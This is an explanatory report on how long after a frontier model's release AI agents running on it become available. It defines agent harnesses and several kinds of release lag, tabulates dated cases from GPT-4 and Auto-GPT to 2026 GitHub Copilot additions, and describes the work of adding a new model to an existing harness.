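# How soon AI agents become widely available after a new frontier model is released

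## What exactly is being forecast?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as finding and fixing a software bug. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models, and other developers build agents on top of them. For each new model, regulators, security teams and safety researchers want to know how soon agents that run on it will be widely available. The answer can range from some weeks before the model's release to many months after it, depending on which event they have in mind.

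### Models and access

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces new text one token at a time. On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. It has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, and it cannot open a file or run a command. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available when it comes out.

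Most frontier models stay on their developers' computers. Outsiders get API (application programming interface) access, which lets them call the model over the internet from their own software, usually for a price per token. The developer can restrict or end that access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training has set, and run the model on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) distinguishes this from fully open source, because the developer usually keeps the training data and training pipeline private. It also notes that a company can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can undo the release.

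A model is also different from the product around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, distinguishes "model release", which gives other people access to the model through an API or a download, from "AI system deployment", which makes it available for use with tools and an interface. A laboratory can do these on different days, which is one reason people disagree about when a model "came out".

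### The agent loop

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, define a coding agent as a language model "running in a loop with tool access that aims to complete a given goal". Take away the word "coding" and the definition holds for agents in general. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for programming work, and it is simpler than the results might suggest:

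1. The user types a task. The program adds it to a prompt that also contains standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The program sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model's output is either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured line of text naming a tool and what to do with it.
4. If the output is a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and goes back to step 2.
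5. If the output is a final message, the loop stops and the user has the next move.

In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model first outputs a command that prints the file. The program runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt, so the model can use it in producing its next output. More rounds can follow, including commands that change the file, until the model outputs a message saying the diagram has been added. If the user then complains that something is missing from the diagram, the loop starts again with the whole conversation so far in the prompt.

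One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each call makes the prompt longer, and every model has a limit on how much text it can take at once, so the program has to shorten the history from time to time. Many agents ask the user's permission before running a risky command.

The software that does all this is called the harness, or the scaffold in older texts. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, a series of articles by Trivedy at the software company LangChain popularized the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" in early 2026. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for software to count as a harness. It must run a loop in which each step depends on the result of the last. It must give the model tools that can change something outside it, not only read. It must choose what goes into the prompt based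 on the task. And it must have at least one control that works regardless of what the model does, such as a cap on tool calls.

Macedo counts even a minimal loop that reruns a project's tests at each step, and reports success only when they pass, as an embryonic harness. A harness also does not need a particular model, so someone who already has a working harness may have little left to build when they gain access to a better model. This does more than any other factor to shorten the wait between a model's release and the wide availability of agents that use it.

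An agent framework is a reusable software library that programmers use to build agents, usually with a choice of models. An agent product is a finished agent that a person can use without writing code. Writers disagree on how frameworks and harnesses relate. Macedo places the framework above the harness, as the layer that coordinates several agents. Chase (2025), in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, places the harness above the framework, with the harness DeepAgents building on the framework LangChain and adding ready-made prompts and tools. Chase admits that the lines are blurry. The disagreement hardly matters for a forecast, because the useful distinction is whether someone must write code to get an agent.

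However, the choice of harness affects what counts as "the same" agent. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* argues that capability depends on the model and harness together, since a strong model can do poorly on long tasks in a bad harness and a more modest model can be more dependable in a good one. The first agent to run on a new model may therefore fall well short of what the model can do in a better harness some months later.

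### Five different waits

"How soon will agents proliferate?" hides at least five questions. Each has its own finishing line.

| Wait | The clock starts | The clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | The model's public release | Someone makes public a working agent that runs on the model |
| Support in existing tools | The model's public release | Users of a named framework or agent product can select the model there |
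| Developer's own product | The model's public release | The laboratory that trained the model offers it in an agent product of its own |
| Broad use | The model's public release | A stated measure of use passes a stated threshold |
| Open-weight equivalent | The closed model's public release | An agent on a downloadable model matches the closed model's agent on a stated test |

For any row, the release lag is a subtraction:

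*L* = *t*(event) − *t*(release)

Here *t*(release) is the date on which the measured period starts and *t*(event) is the date on which it ends. A forecaster who collects *L* for past models gets a base rate, which is how fast the same event happened in comparable cases. Some of those cases will be censored, meaning the event had not yet happened when the forecaster gathered the data.

The events in the table may not happen in the order listed. For example, a laboratory can launch its own agent product on the day it releases the model, before any outside programmer can try it. The events also require different evidence. A single dated page of code is enough to establish the first agent, and Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, is the example most people remember. A vendor's announcement is enough to establish support.

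Broad use has no natural threshold, so a forecaster has to choose one. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 software projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, for traces that coding agents leave behind, such as instruction files and co-author lines. By February 2026 they estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of the projects had adopted a coding agent. A forecaster could define broad use as 25% adoption on a measure like this. But the estimate covers coding agents running on any model, so it cannot by itself show when a particular model came into broad use.

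The open-weight wait is the hardest to pin down, because "equivalent" means nothing until someone names a test. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. Other tests give other answers. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, with the gap varying from one capability to another. It helps to split this wait in two:

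*L*(open-weight agent) = [*t*(open model) − *t*(closed release)] + [*t*(agent) − *t*(open model)]

The first bracket is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. (This assumes that the closed model was the first to reach that level and did so on its release date.) The second bracket is the time it takes to get the open-weight model working in a harness. Closing the first gap requires training a model, while closing the second can be as simple as changing a setting.

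### When the clock starts

A single model can have three possible start dates: when the developer announces the model, when it gives limited access to chosen partners or testers, and when it opens general access to anyone who signs up or pays. These may fall on the same day or be weeks apart.

Suppose a laboratory announces a model on March 1 and immediately gives a few partner companies access. On March 8, one partner turns it on for its customers in an agent they already have. The API opens to everyone on March 15. The lag is 7 days if counted from the announcement and −7 days if counted from general access. Both figures are correct, but averaging lags that were counted in different ways gives a meaningless result. A careful record keeps all three dates and states which one the lag is counted from.

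Negative lags also happen in practice. When OpenAI unveiled GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed the same day that its Bing chatbot already ran on the model, GeekWire reported. Fortune (2023) puts the head start at five weeks, so *L* was about −35 days from the announcement. Microsoft said Bing users had been getting an early version of GPT-4, and the chatbot answered questions rather than carrying out tasks in the sense used here. The same can happen with agents, though, because a partner with early access to a model can release a finished product that runs on it before the model is announced.

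When an agent becomes available soon after a new model is released, it is usually because the harness already existed. GitHub sells Copilot, a programming assistant with agent features, in which the user picks a model from a menu. On October 13, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon in GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) announced that Google's newest frontier model was on the menu. Thirteen days later, *GPT-6.1 Terra in GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) announced the addition of a new OpenAI model, which users could select in Copilot's command-line tool and its cloud agent, among other places. Neither notice describes a new agent, and both mention results from early testing, so GitHub already had each model working with the harness before customers could select it.

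These notices give only *t*(event). Computing the lag also requires the release date, which has to come from Google or OpenAI. "Generally available" meant slightly different things in the two cases, because Copilot Pro subscribers got the OpenAI model, while the plans listed for Google's started one tier higher, at Pro+.

### Making "widely available" checkable

A forecast is of little use if people can argue afterwards about whether it came true. The best ready-made definition comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. The index documents what developers disclose about their agents, especially on safety. To decide which agents to include, Staufer and colleagues applied three groups of criteria to 95 candidates.

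To count as an agent, a system had to meet every criterion. It had to do most of a task independently, though it could still rely on the user for critical decisions. It had to pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, which in practice meant reliably making at least three tool calls on its own. It had to be able to choose its tools and change things on a computer. It also had to adapt to new tasks instead of performing one narrow function.

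An agent met the impact requirement if it satisfied any one of three criteria. The first was public interest, measured by at least 10,000 Google searches or, for open-source projects, 20,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). The second was that its developer was worth at least $1 billion. The third was that its developer belonged to one of several named groups, such as the signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

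An agent again had to meet every practical criterion. It had to be publicly available, work off the shelf with little configuration and no software engineering expertise, and serve general purposes.

This definition leaves out much of what people mean by proliferation. It excludes frameworks, because they need a programmer, as well as limited pre-releases and agents that a company uses only internally. It also excludes agents for a single field. Staufer and colleagues leave out GitHub Copilot as too narrowly about code, but include Anthropic's Claude Code because it can do general tasks by writing code. Under these rules, neither of GitHub's October announcements would count as the arrival of a widely available agent. The totals also depend on the rules. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* for the 2024 edition reported 67 qualifying systems, more than twice the later figure. The total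 fell because the later edition had tighter criteria and covered fewer systems in more depth, not because agents had become rarer.

Two changes would make the definition fit for forecasting. The first is to the impact criterion, which a product from a billion-dollar company meets on its first day, even if it has no users. A forecaster who cares about how widely agents spread should keep the thresholds for searches and stars and drop the ones about the developer. Searches and stars still measure attention more than use, and stars in particular are an imperfect signal.

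The second change has to tie the agent to the model. The Index asks whether an agent qualified on one date, whereas a forecast needs the first date on which an agent both qualified and ran on the new model:

*t*(event) = the later of *t*(agent qualifies) and *t*(agent supports the model)

A new agent must first reach 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars, which can take a while. An established agent passed that threshold before the new model existed, so its wide-availability date is the day the model appears in its menu, which can be release day. The agent's earlier searches and stars don't measure broad use, which depends on how many people go on to select the new model.

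## How long did it take after past model releases?

Since early 2025, people have usually been able to run an agent on a new frontier model the day it was released. After GPT-4's release in March 2023, the first agent to attract attention appeared about two weeks later. The time it takes for an agent to become famous is a poor measure of how soon agents are available. Auto-GPT was famous within three weeks of GPT-4's release, OpenClaw took about two months to become popular, and some major releases led to no famous agent.

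A fair record has to start from model releases rather than from famous agents. The large laboratories release models so often that nearly every famous agent appeared shortly after a model release. The releases covered here run from GPT-4 to two models of October 2026, and include Claude 3 and GPT-4.5 because little followed them.

### GPT-4, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. ChatGPT Plus subscribers got access immediately, while programmers had to join a waitlist for the API, with priority for people who contributed tests of the model. OnMSFT's *OpenAI head Sam Altman announces ChatGPT-4* (2023) quotes Altman describing the same split that day. The API became generally available on July 6, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability* (2023). For the first 114 days, only people who had come off the waitlist could build on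 GPT-4.

One of them was Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh who ran a small company called Significant Gravitas. His program, Auto-GPT, takes a goal from the user and repeatedly prompts the model to break it into tasks and work through them with little further input.

Sources disagree about when Auto-GPT was released. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* reports that Richards released a first version, called EntrepreneurGPT, on March 16, two days after GPT-4. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that he uploaded it to GitHub on March 30, and Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* gives the same date for the open-source release. The dates may both be correct but refer to different events. Brevis Research's *AutoGPT*, an unsigned history of the project, reports that GitHub's records show Richards created the repository on March 16.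 He could have kept it private at first, so the creation date doesn't establish that anyone else could use the program.

On March 30 Richards posted a demo and invited people to try the code, so the agent was available by then. The lag is therefore 16 days at most and perhaps as little as 2. It could be put at 18 if an agent must be able to run its own code, since Auto-GPT gained that ability on April 1, according to Brevis Research. Counted from general API access, the lag is −98 days, because the demo came 98 days earlier.

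Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, praised "AutoGPTs" on April 2. AutoGPT topped GitHub's global trending list on April 3, 20 days after GPT-4's release, according to Know Your Meme. It passed 100,000 stars on April 21, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*.

These early agents were not very useful. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware spent a couple of weeks with Auto-GPT and BabyAGI and could not find one practical use that either did well. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a study of 15 open-source agent frameworks, suggests that interest faded within months partly because Auto-GPT tended to get stuck in loops, which used up the money its users had paid for API calls. So an agent existed after 16 days, but one that could reliably finish a job took a good deal longer.

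BabyAGI followed on April 2, by Latent Space's dating, a lag of 19 days. Its creator, Yohei Nakajima, was a venture capital investor rather than a professional programmer. Kahn reports that he had seen people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wanted to automate the whole thing. His program kept a list of tasks, asked the model to do the first one, stored the result, then asked for new tasks and reordered the list. The original didn't act on its answers, but other developers, including a team from LangChain, soon made versions that could act on the internet. Under a strict definition of "agent" that requires tools, the original BabyAGI was only a task planner, and the date of the first version that could act is less certain.

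The idea of LLM agents is older than GPT-4. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023) collected thirteen projects as of April 19, 2023, and more than half of them predate GPT-4. One is ReAct, a 2022 method from Google researchers and others in which a model alternates between reasoning in text and calling a tool. Another is LangChain's agent feature, which its creator, Harrison Chase, called "NOT a new idea, just a reframing" of work like ReAct. Zhang and colleagues date the LangChain repository to October 2022, five months before GPT-4.

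Sixteen days is the lag from GPT-4's release to the first agent that became well known, and the first agent may have come sooner. A programmer who already had a LangChain agent and got through the waitlist on the first day could have run it on GPT-4 that afternoon, but without a famous demo, nobody would remember the date.

Still, Auto-GPT was due in good part to GPT-4. Richards built it to see what GPT-4 would do with some autonomy, and he advertised it that way. But users still on the GPT-4 waitlist could run Auto-GPT on the older GPT-3.5, so even its early spread was not entirely due to the new model.

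### Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenClaw

OpenClaw looks at first like an even faster case. It is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram, and can use the owner's email, calendar and files. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it under the name Warelay on November 24, 2025, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. But Willison (2026) dates the first commit (the first saved version of the code) to November 25, so the lag is either zero days or one day.

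Warelay was almost certainly not a response to Opus 4.5. Steinberger had derived it from an assistant he had already made and named after Claude, and he could hardly have conceived, written and published it on the day the model came out. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 a month later, Warelay would presumably still have appeared when it did. The gap of zero days therefore doesn't belong in any average of how fast developers respond to releases.

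The new model may still explain some of what happened next, though very little happened at first. Steinberger renamed the project CLAWDIS in December, Clawdbot in early January, Moltbot on January 27 after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and OpenClaw three days later. It went viral around the time of the last two name changes, roughly nine weeks after publication. By February 15, Willison counted 10,000 commits from 600 contributors and 196,000 stars.

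One explanation is that Opus 4.5 made such an assistant good enough to recommend to a friend, and that word took two months to spread. Another is that contributors had changed the software so much by the time it went viral that it was hardly the same as the first version. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, also opened just as OpenClaw was taking off, and its fame brought the project a lot of publicity. And OpenClaw works with several models, including OpenAI's GPT models and DeepSeek's, so some of the new users weren't running Claude.

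Dates alone don't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to run the same version of OpenClaw on the same tasks with Opus 4.5 and with the model before it. If OpenClaw worked about as well with the older model, the release mattered little, but if it kept failing, the release probably made its later spread possible. Figures on which models users selected in January 2026 would also help. Without such evidence, we can say only that OpenClaw was a popular agent that arrived in the Opus 4.5 period.

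The same caution applies to later versions. OpenClaw 2.0 came out on August 30, 2026, with easier installation, a new interface and shared sessions. These are changes to the harness, so it would be a mistake to record the time since the last frontier model release before it as a lag.

### Models that arrived with an agent

In 2025, AI labs began to supply the first agents for their new models themselves. Staufer and colleagues date the first release of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, to February 24, the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They date its general release to May 22, the day Anthropic released Claude 4. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on November 18 together with Antigravity, a new programming tool built around agents. In each case, the developer's own product was available on the same day as the model.

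OpenAI's Deep Research had a negative lag. This agent searches the web for several minutes or longer and writes a report with citations. OpenAI launched it on February 2, 2025, and said it ran on a version of o3, a model that the company had announced in December 2024 but had not yet released. The o3 model itself became publicly available on April 16. Deep Research therefore arrived 44 days after the announcement of its model and 73 days before the model's release. Outside developers could use the agent for more than two months before they could build one of their own on o3. (The version inside Deep Research had extra training for browsing, so the match with the public model is imperfect.)

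Some of the labs' own products took longer. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, 255 days later, on January 23, 2025. Operator ran on a model that combined GPT-4o's vision with further training for using a computer. This suggests that OpenAI spent some of that time making a model that could do the job, rather than writing software around it.

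For support in existing tools, GitHub Copilot gives the longest consistent series. GitHub added Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on the day each model came out, usually as a preview. Before that there was a longer wait. GitHub first announced a choice of models from different companies on October 29, 2024, and one of them was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had first come out on June 20, 131 days earlier. (Anthropic had issued an improved version a week before the announcement, so someone who counts from that version gets 7 days.)

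Copilot probably adds new models faster than the average tool, because its owner, Microsoft, is one of the customers that labs give early access to. A volunteer project without early access has to wait until the model is available through the API.

Copilot added Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026. These additions belong to the same series, but their lag can't be calculated without the models' release dates.

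### Releases that no notable agent followed

GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a release after which no notable new agent appeared that depended on the model. OpenAI released it on February 27, 2025, as its largest model so far, at a very high price. OpenAI withdrew it from the API on July 14, 137 days later, after offering developers a cheaper replacement. A forecast that a prominent agent would be built for GPT-4.5 within six months would have been wrong, as would the same forecast with a longer deadline.

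Anthropic had no agent product when it released Claude 3 on March 4, 2024. It still had none 108 days later, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 3 as the company's leading model. The startup Cognition introduced Devin, a programming agent, eight days after Claude 3's release, but the timing alone doesn't show that Devin used Claude 3.

The dates that Zhang and colleagues collected allow a broader check. They give the month in which each of their 15 repositories began, from LangChain in October 2022 to two frameworks from Google and Microsoft in April 2025:

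| Year | Months in which the frameworks began |
|---|---|
| 2022 | October (LangChain) |
| 2023 | February (Langflow, Semantic Kernel), March (AutoGPT), June (MetaGPT), August (LangGraph, AutoGen), October (CrewAI) |
| 2024 | January (AgentScope), June (Pydantic AI), August (Mastra), December (smolagents) |
| 2025 | March (OpenAI Agents SDK), April (Google's Agent Development Kit, Microsoft Agent Framework) |

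A model released in a randomly chosen month between October 2022 and February 2025 would have had an 86% chance (25 months out of 29) of one of these frameworks beginning in that month or the two months after it. The appearance of a major new agent framework within three months of a release is therefore almost worthless as evidence that the release caused it.

The four months that fail the test are November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT; February 2024; March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3; and September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model. If big releases reliably led to new frameworks, the three months with these releases would be among the least likely to fail.

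Zhang and colleagues chose repositories that were still prominent in early 2026, and they warn that this underrepresents projects that were short-lived or never caught on. At least one framework probably started in the weeks after ChatGPT's release and was later abandoned. Including such projects would shrink the gaps and weaken the case that nothing followed those three releases. It would also move the 86% closer to 100%, which would make the attribution problem worse. The sample also covers only frameworks, so it excludes finished products such as Devin and OpenClaw.

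### The dated record

The table below lists the cases in order of model release. A minus sign means the agent came first, and "over" means the event had not happened by the time the model was replaced or withdrawn. Where the source is a company, the dates are for its own launches.

| Model and release date | Agent and date | Wait | Days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | Auto-GPT, March 30, 2023 | First agent | 16 (possibly 2) | Kahn; Know Your Meme |
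| GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | BabyAGI, April 2, 2023 | Later outside agent | 19 | Latent Space |
| Claude 3, March 4, 2024 | No Anthropic agent by June 20, 2024 | Developer's own product | over 108 | Anthropic |
| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | Operator, January 23, 2025 | Developer's own product | 255 | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 20, 2024 | GitHub Copilot, October 29, 2024 | Support in existing tools | 131 | GitHub |
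| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 24, 2025 | Claude Code, same day | Developer's own product | 0 | Staufer and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 24, 2025 | GitHub Copilot, same day | Support in existing tools | 0 | GitHub |
| GPT-4.5, February 27, 2025 | No notable new agent by July 14, 2025 | Developer's own product | over 137 | OpenAI |
| o3, April 16, 2025 | Deep Research, February 2, 2025 | Developer's own product | −73 | OpenAI |
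| Claude 4, May 22, 2025 | Claude Code general release, same day | Developer's own product | 0 | Staufer and colleagues |
| Claude 4, May 22, 2025 | GitHub Copilot, same day | Support in existing tools | 0 | GitHub |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | GitHub Copilot, same day | Support in existing tools | 0 | GitHub |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | Antigravity, same day | Developer's own product | 0 | Google |
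| Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | GitHub Copilot, same day | Support in existing tools | 0 | GitHub |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | GitHub Copilot, same day | Support in existing tools | 0 | GitHub |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | OpenClaw (as Warelay), November 24 or 25, 2025 | None, a coincidence | 0 or 1 | Willison |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | GitHub Copilot, October 13, 2026 | Support in existing tools | no lag computed | GitHub |
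| GPT-6.1 Terra, 2026 | GitHub Copilot, October 26, 2026 | Support in existing tools | no lag computed | GitHub |

The wait for the first agent ends when any agent runs on the model, including a developer's own product, or when the model appears in Copilot's menu. This gives usable figures for seven models: GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude 4, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are excluded because agents were certainly running on both long before the dates in the table.

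| Wait | Cases with a lag | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 7 | 0 days | −73 to 16 days |
| Support in existing tools | 6 | 0 days | 0 to 131 days |
| Developer's own product | 5 | 0 days | −73 to 255 days |
| Broad use | 0 | none | none |
| Open-weight equivalent | 0 | none | none |

These medians are less reliable than the row of zeros makes them look. All six support cases come from one tool, GitHub Copilot, and two of the five cases for the developer's own product involve the same product, Claude Code. Three laboratories account for all the cases, so they are far from independent. If Claude 3 and GPT-4.5 were included as releases for which the event never happened, there would be seven cases for the developer's own product. The median would still be zero, but the range would have no upper end.

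Nobody has measured the time from one model's release to broad use of agents running on that model, so that row is empty. The nearest substitute is the time to wide public attention, which was about 20 days for Auto-GPT after GPT-4 and about nine weeks for OpenClaw after Opus 4.5, though it is doubtful whether the attention to OpenClaw can be attributed to Opus 4.5. The open-weight row is empty because no case meets the definition, which requires matching performance in a stated test. For example, Chinese developers had OpenClaw working with DeepSeek's models by March 2026, but they did not show in such a test that it matched OpenClaw on Claude.

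### How fast people copied agent products

Some of the shortest intervals on record, often quoted as proof of how fast agents spread, measure how long it took other people to build an open version of a finished agent that a company had shown. These intervals start at the product's launch, not a model's release, and the copy usually runs on a model that was already on sale. Including them with the intervals above would make the response to new models look faster than it was.

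The first well-known case is Devin. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) announced it on March 12, 2024, as an agent that could plan and carry out engineering tasks with its own command line, code editor and browser. *One Year of OpenHands* (Neubig, 2025) dates the start of OpenDevin, the best-known open copy, to the same day. There was nothing to run yet, so the lag was not zero. Robert Brennan, an early contributor, recalls in a history by OpenHands (the project's current name) that when he found OpenDevin, it was one paragraph announcing a plan to build an open-source Devin. The first code he saw after that was a mock-up of Devin's screen.

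Another copy, Devika, began as a hackathon-style project, and its creator built the first version in about 20 hours, according to E2B, a company that sells infrastructure for agents. That figure is the time spent building, not the time between Devin's announcement and Devika's release.

SWE-agent provides a firmer date. Researchers at Princeton released it on April 2, 2024, 21 days after Devin was announced. It solved about 12% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, while Cognition had reported almost 14% for Devin on a sample of the same set. The Princeton group had created SWE-bench and was probably working on an agent before Devin appeared, so SWE-agent is better described as an open rival than as a copy. Either way, anyone with some programming skill and an API key could run it long before Devin was generally available. E2B noted that only a few selected people had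 access to Devin at the time, and Cognition did not open it to general customers until December 10, 2024, nearly nine months after the announcement.

Deep Research drew a faster response. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and tools, gave itself 24 hours to reproduce it and published the result on February 4, 2025, two days after OpenAI's launch. On GAIA, a test of general assistants that need to search and use tools, the copy scored about 55%, against about 67% for the original. The copy used OpenAI's o1 because o3, the model behind Deep Research, was not yet available to outsiders, so it made the design of Deep Research more widely available but not the model. Hugging Face also already had its own agent framework, smolagents, which Zhang and colleagues date to December 2024.

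A Chinese startup launched Manus on March 6, 2025, as an invitation-only general agent that could research, write code and build websites on its own computer in the cloud. Developers from the MetaGPT project released OpenManus within about a day and said the prototype had taken three hours. Here too, the developers already had a framework, since MetaGPT dates from June 2023. OpenManus reproduced the general design of Manus but was not its equal.

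| Product and launch | Open substitute | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Devin, March 12, 2024 | SWE-agent, April 2, 2024 | 21 |
| Deep Research, February 2, 2025 | Hugging Face's version, February 4, 2025 | 2 |
| Manus, March 6, 2025 | OpenManus, about March 7, 2025 | about 1 |

Across three cases, the median time until a copy appeared was 2 days, with a range of about 1 to 21 days. All three are famous products, which attract people who want credit for copying them first, so an obscure product may never be copied.

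Manus appeared most of a year after the model it was first designed around, but developers took only about a day to imitate it. Its co-founder Yichao Ji said that the product used Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and that the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the one available when the team started building. That model came out on June 20, 2024, 259 days before Manus.

### When most agent products appeared

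The cases so far are all well known, so they are a poor sample. The two editions of the AI Agent Index are more systematic, but they record when each agent came out, not how long after a model's release.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 agents as of the end of 2024. The earliest dated from the start of 2023, and about half came out in the second half of 2024, about twice the share expected if releases had been spread evenly over those two years. For the later edition, Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of 30 agents came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025, with a surge from late 2024 onwards. That figure combines new releases with updates to older products. ChatGPT and Perplexity, for instance, both date from 2022 and became agents only through later additions.

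Both findings probably overstate the acceleration. Casper and colleagues included only systems that were available in 2024, and they left out open-source systems that could no longer compete off the shelf, often because of their age. Their count therefore misses agents that were released and discontinued in 2023, whereas agents released in late 2024 had little time to be discontinued. They also left out AutoGPT, the best-known agent of 2023, because they considered it a development framework without a qualifying agent of its own. The surge is likely real, given how many large companies launched their first agents in this period, but its size is uncertain.

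The dates also don't capture the quickest way a new model reaches users, which is through an existing agent that switches to it. Casper and colleagues gave each named system one entry in the Index, regardless of its version or underlying model. If an agent deployed in 2023 switched to a new model the day that model was released in 2024, its deployment date would still be 2023.

The Index dates do show how long new products take to come out. About half of the 67 agents came out more than 15 months after GPT-4, which was already good enough to inspire Auto-GPT. Staufer and colleagues similarly note that models such as GPT-4 are older than most of the agents in their own sample, and that making a model capable is a separate step from turning it into a product.

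## How does existing tooling shorten the wait?

In March 2023, Toran Richards wrote his own loop, prompts and the code that turned GPT-4's text into commands. In late 2026, a developer who already has a harness can often run a new model in it by changing one setting. Most of the work is still necessary, but other people have already done it. Programmers published the loop and the tool connections as free software, companies settled on common formats, and the laboratories trained their models to produce tool calls that a program can read reliably. The developer still has to find out how well the new model works in the old harness, which can take much longer than changing the setting.

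### What it takes to add a model

*kw-bench* (Salapa, 2026) lists the settings needed to run one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in four harnesses. OpenCode and micro-cc, which work with models from many companies, needed little more than the model's name. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which come from labs with their own models, needed several changes, and these illustrate most of the steps.

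A developer starts by entering the model's name and its endpoint, the web address that receives requests. If the harness already runs older models from the same company, the endpoint usually stays the same and only the name changes. This applies to most popular agents, since nearly all of the 30 that Staufer and colleagues surveyed rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A model from a different company can take more work. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* that each provider has its own API and that switching often requires extensive code changes. Claude Code and Codex do not natively support each other's APIs, according to *Skill Roulette* (2026). Salapa avoided this problem by using OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models and accepts requests in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats.

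The harness must also describe its tools in a form the model can use, and read the calls the model sends back. Salapa had to switch off Codex's tools for patching files and searching because DeepSeek's model could not call them through OpenRouter. Some mismatches appear only once the agent is working. For example, Claude Code's file reader returned PDF pages as images, which the model could not use.

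The harness also needs the correct context limit, the amount of text the model can take at once. If this number is wrong, the harness either shortens the history too early or sends more than the model accepts. Codex assumes a limit of 272,000 tokens for any model missing from its catalog, so Salapa added an entry with a limit of one million. OpenCode and micro-cc got the right figure from their own model lists. The separate limit on the length of each reply is just as easy to miss. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to raise this limit in the harness OpenHands because its default for an unfamiliar endpoint was 16,000 tokens.

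The standing instructions may need rewriting as well. OpenCode picks its instructions by matching the model's name against a list of patterns. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in OpenCode and two other harnesses. OpenCode gave all seven its default instructions, even the well-known Claude Opus 5.5. So a model can run on its first day with generic instructions, but someone has to work out later whether different wording would help.

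The last step is a regression test, in which the developer runs a fixed set of tasks with the old model and the new one to see whether anything has become worse. Small tests are unreliable for this. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a difference of 13 percentage points only about half the time, while 445 tasks detect one of about 5 points four times in five. The larger test would cost less than $200 at the rate they paid for Claude Opus 5.5 on hard programming problems, about $0.40 per task.

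Developers rarely publish how long each step takes, so these are rough estimates based on the work involved. Changing the model's name, endpoint and limits takes minutes if the harness already supports the provider's API. Writing a translation for an unfamiliar API might take a day or two. Tuning the instructions and tracking down failures that appear only in long tasks can take weeks, because every fix requires another round of tests. Agents built on a framework may also have to wait for its maintainers, and updating the framework can break things. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that version conflicts and similar problems affected over 23% of agent projects.

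### Where the ready-made parts came from

LangChain, which dates from October 2022, gave programmers one way to call models from many companies. An agent's code calls LangChain, and LangChain translates the call for the provider. When a new model needs a different translation, one person can write it, and everyone who uses the library gets it with the next update. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the 590 people who contributed to frameworks from more than one organization, about 82.5% had worked on LangChain.

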